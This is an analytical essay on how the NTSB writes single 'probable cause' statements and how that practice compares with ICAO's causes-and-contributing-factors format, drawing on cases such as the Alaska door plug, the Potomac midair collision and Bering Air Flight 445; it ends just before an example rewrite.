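# Single "probable cause" statements in official accident reports

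## What a cause statement is and how it entered accident reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant accidents on railways, highways, waterways and pipelines. It ends an investigation with a short formal statement of what most probably caused the accident, which it calls the "probable cause". General Aviation News reprinted a very small one in February 2026, about an engine failure in a light aircraft, a Bearhawk:

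> Probable Cause: A loss of engine power as a result of carburetor ice.

That line is the probable cause itself. The NTSB added another sentence, which begins "Contributing to the outcome", to identify the contributing factor as the pilot's failure to effectively use carburetor heat (warm air that keeps ice from forming).

The NTSB could have reversed this order, naming the pilot first and treating the ice as the mechanism, and the physics would have been the same. It did name the pilot first in a fatal crash of an RV-12, another light aircraft, which General Aviation News covered in June 2026. The probable cause was the pilot's faulty installation of the control stick pushrods, and the contributing factor was that nobody caught the mistake while building, inspecting or maintaining the plane. Some statements list no contributing factor. When a crop duster hit some ducks, lost engine power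 and nosed over after a forced landing, the NTSB cited only the collision with the ducks.

Each accident gets one probable cause statement, but that statement can name more than one cause. The NTSB prints "probable cause(s)" in its short reports, and the National Agricultural Aviation Association tells its members in *NTSB Investigation Process* that the agency determines "one or more probable causes".

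### The parts of a report

A full report gives the facts, analysis, findings, probable cause and recommendations, in that order. The NTSB's July 2026 report on the crash of Bering Air Flight 445 has all of these parts.

The facts in an accident report are what investigators can document. On February 6, 2025, a Cessna Caravan on a commuter flight to Nome, Alaska, hit pack ice about 12 miles offshore, and all ten people on board died. *NTSB Cites Airspeed, Weight in Bering Air Accident* (Ryan, 2026) reports that airspeed fell from about 160 knots to 110, recovered to 126, then fell to 99, when the autopilot disengaged. The flight's paperwork listed 1,000 pounds of fuel, but the avionics data indicated 1,464.

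Analysis is the reasoning from those facts. In its release *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* (2026), the NTSB reasoned that managing the ice protection system in severe icing had added to the pilot's workload as he was preparing his approach. He became less aware of the situation, and the plane slowed until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The plane was also about 991 pounds over its limit for those conditions, which left him less margin to recover.

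A finding is a numbered conclusion of the investigation, and it need not concern a cause. The NTSB found that air traffic controllers had followed their procedures and had not contributed to the crash, and that the ice protection system had worked as designed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002) instructed staff to include a conclusion ruling out an issue that turned out to have played no part. It also instructed them to treat a conclusion as something drawn from the facts, not as a fact itself.

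A cause statement includes only some of an investigation's findings. For Flight 445, the NTSB attributed the crash to inadequate airspeed management combined with excess weight. *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in crash* (Bohrer, 2026) lists the contributing factors as the company's record of overweight flights and inadequate oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crash was "not the result of a single failure", which is broadly consistent with a statement of this form.

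The NTSB addresses recommendations to whoever can act on them. In this case, it urged the FAA to require training for most charter and air taxi operators in preventing and recovering from loss of control. The NTSB can issue recommendations before it determines a cause. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, it sent the FAA urgent recommendations that March but did not finish the investigation until early 2026, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

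Much of this is based on the but-for test, which a factor passes if the accident would not have happened without it. If a bath overflows because someone left the tap running with the plug in, the running tap and the plug both pass, but the color of the bathmat does not.

Many factors in an accident can pass the but-for test. In *An Accident of History*, Peter Galison examines the NTSB's investigation of Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737 that took off from Washington in a snowstorm on January 13, 1982 and struck the 14th Street Bridge. Investigators concluded that ice had blocked pressure probes in the engines, so the main thrust gauges showed the takeoff setting of 2.04 while the engines delivered only 1.70. Ice and snow had also built up on the wings. Boeing's engineers tested the low thrust and the ice on the wings in a flight simulator and found that neither was fatal alone but that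 together they reproduced the crash, so both pass the test.

But the nonstandard nozzle on a deicing truck, which delivered a mixture with 18 percent glycol instead of 30, may also pass the but-for test. The lack of better procedures for holding planes at the gate is another candidate, because such procedures would have shortened the wait between deicing and takeoff. Galison lists more. An investigator who has only the but-for test is left with a long list of causes and no way to choose among them.

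### How the NTSB produces the statement

Under the NTSB's party system, companies and other outside organizations with technical knowledge of an accident join the investigation, do much of the early work and help establish the facts. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation. The NTSB chooses the other parties, typically the operator, the manufacturers and the unions, and sometimes an airport or the emergency services. In *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB credits the system with letting it stretch its resources over about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other modes of transport.

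Because the parties have money and reputations at stake, the NTSB lets them help with the facts but not the analysis. The agency alone analyzes the facts and determines the cause, according to *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, its guidance for the companies involved. The parties' lawyers and press officers may not attend the evening progress meetings at the accident site, and no party may publicly suggest that another played a role in the accident. Late in the process, the parties take part in a technical review, where they check the factual reports for errors and can propose further lines of inquiry but may not argue about what the facts mean.

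Each party may submit its own written proposals for the findings, probable cause and recommendations, with copies to all the others. These submissions go into the public docket, the file of evidence that the NTSB opens to everyone. An airline and an aircraft maker can each put a preferred cause on the record, but neither votes on the official one.

Staff draft the report internally before the Board's members see it. The 2002 manual describes this process, though it is staff guidance and its details may have changed since. Staff first meet to settle the main issues and "the thrust of the probable cause". A report writer then circulates drafts, and senior managers comment on them. The earliest drafts may have no cause statement. The members receive the result at least two weeks before they meet, with a memo on any disagreements staff could not resolve. Until the members vote, staff are supposed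 to speak only of a *proposed* cause.

The Board has five seats, and the president nominates and the Senate confirms each member for a five-year term. For major accidents, the members meet in public, question the staff, and vote on the findings, recommendations and probable cause. They can adopt the draft, change it or send it back for more work. Decisions require a majority vote, and members may file concurring or dissenting opinions, according to slides on the agency's procedures on a National Academies website.

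The vote comes before the public can read the full report. Before the January 27, 2026, meeting on the Washington collision, The Air Current (2026) expected the final report to follow within two weeks.

On a board this size, very few votes can settle a cause. The NTSB (2026) announced in August that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, would retire on October 2. Ryan (2026) pointed out in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three members unless someone else took a seat first. With three members, two votes are enough.

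But few reports go to a public vote. In 2025 the members adopted 18 investigation reports, and staff issued 1,418 under delegated authority, with an office director's approval instead of a vote. About one report in eighty went through the full procedure. Staff would normally issue a statement like the Bearhawk one, about a small plane with ice in its carburetor, on their own.

After the vote, a party to the investigation or anyone else with a direct interest can petition the NTSB to reconsider its analysis or probable cause by presenting new facts or showing that the reasoning was faulty. If staffing allows, someone who did not work on the original investigation writes the response to the petition.

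### From secrecy to a public cause, 1926 to 1934

Congress first ordered federal investigations of aircraft accidents in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the job to the Department of Commerce. According to Rosa's *Federal Accident Investigations* (2018), which relies largely on the historian Nick Komons, the Act let the Secretary of Commerce decide what to publish. In 1926 and 1927, the department's Aeronautics Branch published a few full reports on major crashes, which named the airline and gave the probable cause. The industry reacted badly, and the department stopped publishing them.

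For the next few years the branch published tables of accident statistics but withheld the details, even from members of Congress who asked for reports. Officials had reasonable grounds for this. The department could not subpoena witnesses, so its investigators depended on pilots who were willing to talk, and pilots might well keep quiet if their words could get them fired.

Lawsuits were the other worry, since nothing in the 1926 Act kept an accident report out of court. In 1930 Colonel Young, the assistant secretary in charge of the branch, defended the silence by arguing that publication would help dishonest lawyers. According to Komons, the underlying fear was that damages suits could put some airlines and manufacturers out of business. At a conference in Chicago that year, Elmer Kintz, head of the branch's legal section, said that if the department gave the cause of an accident to everyone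 who asked, it would be appearing in civil cases "from now until doomsday". Others at the conference answered that coroners released facts about deaths in air accidents without trouble.

In 1931 an airliner crash killed Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach. Public pressure forced the investigators to explain the crash. They issued several contradictory explanations, then had to retract them after discovering a mechanical defect in every Fokker F-10A, the type involved. The branch pulled the type from passenger service but still would not tell the public why.

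Rosa holds that this one investigation "singlehandedly" changed how the government handles air accidents. That is probably slightly overstated, since Congress and the press had already been objecting to the secrecy for years, and the law did not change until three years later. But the old policy probably had little credibility left after the Rockne crash.

In 1934 Congress amended the Act to require the Secretary to publish a report on the probable cause of every fatal aircraft accident. Congress also gave him the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence, which addressed the fear that pilots would stop talking. As a compromise, it barred the use of the reports "for any purpose in any suit or action" arising from the accident. The bar is still law, although courts now admit factual reports and exclude the NTSB's conclusions about cause.

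### The phrase since 1934, and the rule against blame

The duty to find a probable cause then passed from one agency to the next. Galison cites the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which required the Civil Aeronautics Authority to determine what happened in each accident, produce a probable cause and recommend ways to avoid a repetition. In 1940 the work moved to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress set up the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974, because an agency that may find failings in the department's regulation should not be part of it.

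The statutory wording has changed slightly over time. An older aviation statute called for a report on the facts of each accident and "the probable cause thereof", a phrase quoted in the revision notes on govinfo, the government's site for official documents. The present law, 49 U.S.C. 1131, also on govinfo, requires the NTSB to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of an accident. Neither phrase mentions contributing factors.

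Most other countries take the format of their accident reports from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. On April 11, 1951, its council adopted rules for accident inquiries as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Countries may depart from these rules if they notify ICAO. NTSB reports follow the Annex's outline, although the American cause statement is about two decades older than the Annex.

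The best-known version of the rule against blame is also in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001), which makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The rule seems to have developed in stages. ICAO's table of amendments lists the objective of an investigation among the subjects of a 1975 revision, and a 1994 revision introduced a provision separating investigations from any proceedings to apportion blame.

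The NTSB works under a similar regulation. Its investigations have no opposing parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. By contrast, critics of the Aeronautics Branch around 1930 asked for the reasons behind each crash and for "putting the blame where it should be", a phrase Rosa quotes from Komons.

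## The case for naming one probable cause

The law requires the NTSB to state a probable cause, so a report that stopped at the findings would probably be illegal. This is a weak argument for the practice on its own, because Congress could change the law. But Congress imposed the duty for a good reason, after the Aeronautics Branch's years of secrecy. An agency with a choice might return to secrecy whenever naming a cause would embarrass an airline, a manufacturer or another part of the government.

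Staff could avoid committing to a cause by writing dozens of accurate findings without saying which ones explain the accident. The vote addresses this by requiring the members to adopt an explanation and put their names to it, which they do in front of an audience for major accidents. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, told the families at the Washington meeting that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time.

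A voting board can also air its members' differences and still give the public one probable cause. Only three members decided the Washington case. The Air Current reported that Alvin Brown's dismissal had left the Board a member short and that Tom Chapman had recused himself over an American Airlines benefits arrangement from an earlier job. Two of the three, Homendy and Todd Inman, differed in emphasis over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Homendy said at the meeting that the NTSB had recommended requiring it 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). Inman wrote separately that much of the airline fleet was far from ready for it. Both still signed the same probable cause statement. This advantage doesn't extend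 to the great majority of reports, though, because staff issue them without a vote.

The public also has an interest in an official answer. The ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008) records the view that if the official investigator does not explain an accident, bodies "with less expertise or impartiality" may do it instead. This is plausible. A medical jet crashed in Philadelphia in 2025, killing all six people on board and two on the ground. In August 2026 the NTSB released new documents but had not yet determined a cause, and PhillyVoice's *3 findings from NTSB investigation into the Northeast Philly medical jet crash* (2026) picked out pilot fatigue, gaps in oversight and faulty settings as possible factors. PhillyVoice used the cautious wording "may have been", but a lawyer or a manufacturer's press office could select from the same documents with less care.

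All this supports having an official explanation, but not yet putting one cause above the others, because a plain list of factors would also explain the accident. Defenders must also argue that readers will pick out a main cause whatever the board does, so the people who spent a year on the evidence should choose it. Press coverage of the Washington collision gives this some support. The Board named several causes, but Military Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (2026) still identified "the main cause".

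### The Alaska Airlines door plug

A common worry is that a single probable cause will single out whoever made the last mistake. The Air Current wrote that the NTSB has often focused narrowly on the acts just before an accident and listed institutional failures only as contributing factors. The defenders' best reply is that two recent probable cause statements put organizational failures first.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 that was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit opening. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely with all 177 people on board.

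Four bolts should have kept the door plug from sliding upward. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug on September 18, 2023, to repair some rivets and closed it the next day. They had to remove the bolts to open it, and nobody put them back. Boeing's procedures also required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but no one made one. Over the following flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch until it came free of its fittings.

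*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (NTSB, 2025) attributes the separation to Boeing's failure to provide adequate "training, guidance, and oversight", without which workers could not consistently follow the company's process for removing parts. The Board could have named the missing bolts as the cause, or the mistake of whoever left them out, since each was necessary for the separation. The probable cause statement mentions the bolts only as parts that the process should have protected.

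The Board named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as the contributing factor, which ranks below the probable cause. This oversight had not made Boeing deal with repeated problems in the same process. The Air Current reported the failures of both Boeing and the FAA as the probable cause, but the Board's text separates them.

The Board reached this answer without learning who had opened the plug. None of the workers said they knew, and an inquiry that had to identify a culprit might have stalled. The investigators could still establish that nobody experienced with door plugs was on duty when the work was done, and that Boeing's written instructions for removing parts had had compliance problems for at least ten years.

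Naming a broader cause may also prevent more accidents. Homendy pointed out that the same deficiencies could just as easily have resulted in a different defect leaving the factory. Naming training and oversight, rather than the missing bolts, directs attention to everything workers remove from an airplane and have to reinstall, instead of to one part of one model.

Ranking the FAA below Boeing seems reasonable, since Boeing's people did the work and the FAA failed to notice that such work kept going wrong. But Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation*, called the FAA the last barrier of defense and asked where it had been. Inman voted for the statement and then wrote separately that the FAA should get "its fair share of attention", presumably because he expected most of it to go to Boeing. The NTSB did not follow the ranking in its recommendations. It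 addressed 11 new ones to the FAA and 8 to Boeing, although some of the FAA's concerned other matters, such as oxygen masks and cockpit recorders.

### The Washington midair collision

The Washington case is a harder test because so much went wrong. On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) contains 74 new findings and 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

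The helicopter was flying Route 4, a published helicopter route that passed close to the approach path for runway 33. The jet was circling to land on that runway. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, which the NTSB found had increased his workload and reduced his awareness of the situation. He told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot, who was probably looking at the wrong lights, answered that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft by eye.

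Poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing that the jet was circling to runway 33, and a keyed microphone blocked a later instruction to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet low, so the crew thought they were under the route's maximum altitude when they were above it. A conflict alert went off in the tower about 26 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not issue a safety alert to either crew.

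Investigators also ruled out some possible causes. They found no sign that fatigue had affected the pilots or controllers, and they judged tower staffing adequate. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, but the NTSB found that this had made no difference, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet was not equipped to receive the broadcast.

The Board sorted what was left as follows.

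| Who or what | Causal | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path; did not regularly review routes and data; did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision near the airport | Did not implement earlier NTSB recommendations, including on ADS-B In; did not follow and fully integrate its own safety management system |
| Air traffic system | Relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving | Unsustainable arrival rate and growing traffic |
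| Tower team | Lost awareness of the situation under a high workload, with no process for assessing risks as they arose | None |
| Helicopter crew | Did not keep effective visual separation | None |
| Army | Did not make sure pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off | Had no fully implemented safety management system |
| Airlines | None | Scheduling practices that strained the tower |
| Equipment | None | Limits of the traffic alerting systems on both aircraft |
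| FAA, operators and others | None | No effective sharing and analysis of data |

This is strong evidence that a probable cause statement can name powerful organizations. The FAA's decision about where to put the route comes first, ahead of anything the crew or the controllers did that night, even though the FAA was a party to the investigation.

The distinction between causes and contributing factors is sometimes unclear, however. The FAA and the Army appear in both categories. The Board classed the FAA's failure to act on recommendations about collisions near the airport as causal and its failure to implement earlier NTSB recommendations as contributing, without explaining the difference in the statement. One possible reason is that some of the first group concerned the route itself. The Eno Center notes that a working group of people who used the airspace had recommended moving or removing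 Route 4, which the FAA had not done.

### Human error as a consequence

Homendy defended this ordering at the January meeting by arguing that "human error in complex systems" is a consequence, not a cause. She said that people make mistakes because of the system they work in, and that several defenses have to fail before one mistake leads to an accident. An investigation that ends with the person who made the mistake therefore ends too early.

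She gave examples from earlier investigations. When SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spacecraft, broke up during a test flight in 2014, the probable cause the Board cited was the failure of the builder, Scaled Composites, to protect against a single human error becoming catastrophic, rather than human error itself. After two floatplanes, a Beaver and an Otter, collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, killing six people, the Board named "the inherent limitations of the see-and-avoid concept" rather than pilot error. See-and-avoid, which also failed in Washington, means that pilots look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them.

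Her third example is an Amtrak train that hit a dump truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022. Investigators found that the crossing's design made it hard for drivers to see trains coming and for heavy trucks to stop. Homendy credited this finding with letting the state's governor address that crossing and 49 others. In her prepared remarks she said the Board "didn't blame the driver". In the concurring statement she filed a week later, she changed this to "didn't limit our investigation to the driver", a more modest claim about the investigation's scope that leaves open whether the probable cause included the driver's actions.

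Taken literally, Homendy's argument rules out the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes as a cause, along with the pilots' errors, because that failure was also a consequence of something, perhaps the FAA's budget or management. But a mistake can be the consequence of one thing and the cause of another. The Board also didn't follow her rule in the statement she was about to vote for. It called the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation causal without mentioning anything that led to it. It followed her rule more closely with the tower team, whose lapses it attributed to workload and the lack of a risk assessment process.

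A more practical version of the argument is much better. Homendy quoted Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, who defined the root cause as what you have to change to keep the accident from happening again. This definition gives a board a reason to put the helicopter route ahead of the crew as a cause. Telling pilots to look harder will not do much about the well-known limits of see-and-avoid. In her concurring statement, Homendy counted 210 accidents and incidents over two decades involving a midair collision, a near miss or a loss of separation, and wrote that the NTSB had raised concerns about see-and-avoid in 45 percent of them. The FAA can move a helicopter route, and it closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 after the NTSB's urgent recommendations of March 2025, long before the Board voted on a cause.

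### Whether the cause is still single

One objection is that the Washington statement names several probable causes rather than one. It runs to about 360 words, compared with eleven for the Bearhawk's engine failure. If one statement can name the FAA, the Army, the helicopter crew and the tower as causes, the word "single" does not seem to mean much.

Defenders can reply that the convention has only ever required a single statement, not a single event or culprit. The members still have to decide which factors to include and whether to call each one causal or contributing. In the Washington case, they reduced 74 findings to about ten factors and called roughly half of them causal.

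The format still has two ranks of cause, and the Board votes on what goes in each. In a flat list, the FAA's placement of the route could appear beside airline scheduling with nothing to show that the Board thought one mattered more. With two ranks, the Board can tell the regulator that its decisions were a cause of the accident and not just part of the background.

This only works if readers notice the ranks, and the early coverage is not encouraging. Godlewski's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* reported several "probable causes", and the summary above the article listed the missing safety alert as a contributing factor, although the final report makes it part of a causal one. The Eno Center left the helicopter crew out of its account of the probable cause. Even the NTSB's own press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in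 Washington* (2026), opened by saying that failures at the FAA and the Army had "contributed to" the collision, the same word the Board uses for the lower rank. If specialists and the NTSB's press office blur the distinction, the general public is unlikely to notice it. The claim that the format gives people a clear answer is much stronger for the Bearhawk accident than for the Washington collision.

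The NTSB did not consistently put organizations first in its later 2026 statements. Its July statement on Bering Air Flight 445 follows the older order that The Air Current described, with airspeed and weight first and the company's record and the FAA's oversight after them.

The difference may be justified, since FAA oversight is less directly linked to the Bering Air stall than a badly placed route is to a collision on it. But Homendy's argument seems to apply to both crashes. An overweight takeoff by a company with a record of overweight flights looks like a consequence of how the company was run, and the Board could have listed the company first, as it did with Boeing.

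Some large cases could add to the evidence. The NTSB (2026) ended its hearing on the fatal accident involving UPS Flight 2976 in May but had yet to issue its analysis and probable cause, and the Philadelphia case had no probable cause as of August. For now, the Alaska and Washington cases show that the members can put an organization in the top rank, and the Bering Air case shows that the format does not require them to.

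## The case for listing causes and contributing factors

Under the format that ICAO recommends to its member states, investigators should list every cause of an accident, both immediate and underlying, and do not have to choose a main one. For Bering Air Flight 445, the list would include the loss of airspeed and the company's record of overweight flights, and nobody would have to vote on which was the main cause.

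ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a paper by the organization's secretariat, describes an accident as several factors coming together, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. In the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, for example, neither the low thrust nor the ice on the wings would have been fatal alone. If both were necessary, the evidence can't show that one of them was *the* cause. An investigator who picks one anyway is expressing a preference, perhaps a sensible one about what is easiest to fix, in a report that most readers will take as fact.

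### ICAO's two definitions

The current edition of Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof, which led to" the accident. Contributing factors are the same kinds of thing, but their absence "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made its consequences less severe. Under both definitions, naming a cause or factor does not imply that anyone was at fault or liable.

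Naming a cause is a claim about what happened, while naming a contributing factor means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it. Suppose a plane lands too fast on a wet runway, runs off the end and hits a concrete wall. The fast landing led to the overrun, so it is a cause. Better drainage might not have saved the plane but would have improved its chances, so the poor drainage is at least a contributing factor. The wall played no part in the overrun, but it also counts as a contributing factor because fewer people would have been hurt without it.

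Most causes are also contributing factors, since removing something that led to an accident usually makes the accident less likely. One exception is a fuel tank with two leaks, either of which would have emptied it in time to stop the engine. Fixing only one leak would not have prevented the engine failure, so neither leak is a contributing factor by itself, although together they led to the failure.

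The NTSB ranks causes above contributing factors, but ICAO's definitions do not. In the Bearhawk accident, the NTSB ranked the carburetor ice above the pilot's failure to use carburetor heat effectively. Under ICAO's definitions, that failure could also be a cause, because it was an omission that led to the loss of power.

The probability test makes it much easier to include organizations. Nobody can prove that closer FAA oversight would have prevented the Bering Air crash, because an inspector might have missed the problem, or the company might have promised to improve and then carried on as before. But it is reasonable to conclude that closer oversight would have made an overweight flight less likely, which is all ICAO's definition of a contributing factor requires. An investigator limited to the but-for test will tend to name the pilot's actions as the cause, because their link to the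 crash is usually the easiest to prove.

The test's weakness is that ICAO sets no minimum reduction in risk. If an extra safety measure would have cut the chance of an accident from 2 in a million to 1.9 in a million, its absence is technically a contributing factor. Almost every missing precaution would qualify, so investigators still have to decide which ones are worth listing, without guidance from the definition.

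ICAO used to define a cause more strictly. The secretariat's 2008 paper quotes the investigation manual of the time, which described a cause as something whose elimination or avoidance "would have prevented the occurrence" or reduced the injuries or damage. The first half of that description is the but-for test. The current edition, ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), omits the description and uses the Annex's definitions instead. A cause is now whatever led to the accident, and the only remaining counterfactual test is the weaker one of whether removing a factor would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

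### The Montréal meeting of October 2008

The choice between the two terms dates from a meeting on accident investigation that ICAO held in Montréal from October 13 to 18, 2008, the first of its kind since 1999. According to ICAO's *Accident Investigation and Prevention (AIG) Divisional Meeting (2008) Report* (2008), 224 participants and observers attended from 75 states and 12 international organizations. The president of ICAO's Council had suspended the issuing of minutes, and the report's section on this subject does not attribute the arguments it lists, so the papers that delegations submitted beforehand are the best evidence of what each one wanted.

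In June, the secretariat wrote its paper on whether to replace "cause" with "contributing factors" in final reports. The aim was to bring the reports into line with safety management, the practice of looking for hazards and controlling them before they lead to an accident. ICAO had already asked states for their views. Several agreed with the change, and one view was that "cause" excludes other explanations in a way that "contributing factors" does not. Another state wanted a way to show which findings were most important, which neither term provides.

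Other states wanted to keep "cause" and use it with "contributing factors". They argued that establishing a cause guides prevention, and some pointed out that national laws required one. ICAO did not name those countries, but the United States is clearly one of them.

The secretariat started with a replacement but ended by proposing that reports list contributing factors in addition to findings and causes, and that the definition of causes include a disclaimer about fault and liability. It also noted that the report format was only a recommended practice, which states could adapt to the circumstances of an accident. A country that disliked the word "causes" therefore already had some freedom to avoid it.

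Australia, whose investigators already preferred "contributing safety factors", responded in September with *Compte rendu des facteurs contributifs dans le rapport final* (2008). Australia objected that a single probable cause could be misleading or too simple and could put the blame on one part of a system. It was also concerned that the word "cause" has a legal use. A court deciding who should pay damages may settle on one factor even if others contributed as much or more to the harm. If safety investigators use the same word, readers will be tempted to draw legal conclusions that the report was never meant to support.

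Australia did not expect the other states to agree to delete "causes", so it proposed writing "causes/contributing factors" throughout Annex 13. It wanted the change in the definitions and binding standards as well as the report format, because otherwise the Annex would give states a choice in one place and require them to list causes in another. It also proposed a single definition for the combined term, covering things without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less serious, or without which another such factor would probably not have arisen. The definition would have kept a version of the but-for test, which ICAO later dropped.

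In a one-page submission, *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), the manufacturers' association ICCAIA said that the word "cause" might suggest "culprits" and that judicial authorities might use it to blame companies and their staff. Aircraft makers have an obvious interest in avoiding such blame, but their concern could still be valid. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, went further in *Conclusions and Safety Recommendations* (2008), offering a replacement text without the word "causes".

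The delegates discussed this on October 14. That day's draft, ICAO's *(Draft) Report to Plenary on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008), recommended that reports list "causes and contributing factors" and gave states no explicit option to leave either out. Before the meeting approved the final text on October 18, the delegates made their agreement conditional on a note saying that states could use either term or both.

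Without minutes, it is hard to know who insisted on the note. Australia is a likely candidate, because it had asked for a choice in its paper and the draft did not offer one. But the note also suited states whose laws require a cause, since they could carry on as before without adding a category that ICAO had not yet defined.

The approved report also records doubts about the exercise. ICAO noted that some of the proposals looked like an indirect way of dealing with the criminalization of accidents, which it called a "very real issue" for some states. This is a good reason not to expect much from a change of vocabulary, since a prosecutor who can open a case after a crash can still open one if the report uses the term "contributing factors". ICAO addressed the problem more directly in the amendment that followed the meeting. It strengthened the rule separating safety investigations from proceedings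 about blame and added a provision to stop judicial inquiries from impeding those investigations.

### From the compromise to the current rules

The meeting could only recommend changes. Before the Council voted, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission arranged to send the proposed amendments to states and international organizations for comment, according to ICAO's *Doc 9914 Supplement No. 1*. The Council adopted the new definition of causes and the choice between the two terms in February 2010, and both became applicable that November. It did not adopt the definition of contributing factors until February 2013, and that definition became applicable on November 14 of that year. For about three years, states could therefore list contributing factors under a format that did not define them.

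Annex 13 still lets countries list causes, contributing factors, or both. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary of the 2024 edition by the airlines' trade association, IATA, describes the conclusions of a final report as findings and "causes and/or contributing factors", including both the immediate and the deeper systemic ones. In the text approved in 2008, the instruction to include the deeper ones applied only to causes. Read literally, that text would have let a country that listed only contributing factors cite the crew's actions and leave out the systemic factors behind them.

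ICAO adopted another amendment in March 2026, which will apply from November 2028. It mainly covers conflicts of interest and investigators' access to evidence. ICAO did not mention any change to the provisions on causes or contributing factors in its announcement.

### Wording a cause without blaming anyone

Both definitions contain a disclaimer about blame, but a disclaimer can do little when a cause is worded as an accusation. ICAO's manual therefore shows investigators how to reword such a sentence, using two versions of the same causes for a landing accident on a badly drained runway.

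ICAO advises against describing a cause as the crew's "mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed". It prefers a statement that the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 16 knots above its reference speed for landing. This is better because it replaces a judgment with a measurement, which is more useful to an engineer or a training captain.

The other example is less convincing. The blaming version lists the failure of airport management to identify and correct the poor drainage, while the neutral one lists "the known and uncorrected lack of runway drainage". The neutral version doesn't mention the managers, but it is arguably worse for them because "known" means that somebody was aware of the problem and didn't fix it. That would probably be more useful to an injured passenger's lawyer than a failure to identify the problem.

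ICAO seems to accept that careful wording can't remove every implication of blame. It tells investigators to minimize that implication as far as practicable, but not to leave out a cause merely because someone might infer blame from it. This is sensible, because an investigator who took the ban on blame literally would have to drop most human actions from the report, and could end up as silent about causes as the Aeronautics Branch was for years.

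The manual also has rules about certainty, which partly answer the complaint that a list lets investigators avoid committing themselves. Investigators should state a cause outright if they are certain of it, and add "probable" or "likely" if they are reasonably sure. They must use the same qualifier in the analysis, the finding and the cause. If the evidence is insufficient, they should state that the causes remain undetermined. They can still describe the most likely scenario, suitably qualified, but should not list possible causes.

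The NTSB calls its statement the "probable cause" whether its members are nearly sure or only fairly sure. Under ICAO's guidance, "probable" applies to individual causes, so a reader can tell which causes in the list the investigators were certain of and which they were less certain of.

### Differences between countries

Countries use this freedom in different ways. ICAO reports that some give causes and contributing factors their own heading, while others mark them within the list of findings by adding "(causal factor)" or "(contributory factor)" to the relevant ones. Some list them in the order they occurred, without ranking them. Others separate "primary causes" from "contributing causes", much as the NTSB does. The American practice of ranking causes therefore fits within ICAO's guidance, and the list position differs from it by making ranking optional.

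Canadian accident reports list causes and risks under separate headings. Investigators often discover a weakness that had nothing to do with the accident. ICAO wants such weaknesses in the final report, but they don't belong in a list of causes. With a heading for risks, investigators can report a worn part or a bad procedure prominently without claiming that it helped cause the accident.

Europe has no single format either. The European Union has a common law on accident investigation, Regulation 996/2010, and a network through which its national investigation authorities advise on policy. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) describes ICAO's latest amendment to Annex 13 as capable of "decisively influencing" that law. But Annex 13 offers a choice on causes and contributing factors, so two countries can both follow it and publish conclusions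 that look quite different.

The drawback is that the same label can mean different things in different countries. Where investigators have stopped using the word "cause", the first contributing factor listed may be what directly brought the plane down, whereas in an NTSB report a contributing factor is something the Board decided to rank below the probable cause. Someone who compares reports from several countries by heading alone, for instance to count how often regulators cause accidents, will get a misleading answer.

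### The same crash in both formats

The Bering Air crash shows how much the format changes. The NTSB put inadequate airspeed management and excess weight in the upper rank, and the company's record and the FAA's oversight in the lower one. An investigator who followed the ICAO manual's advice on order and wording might write something like this instead:

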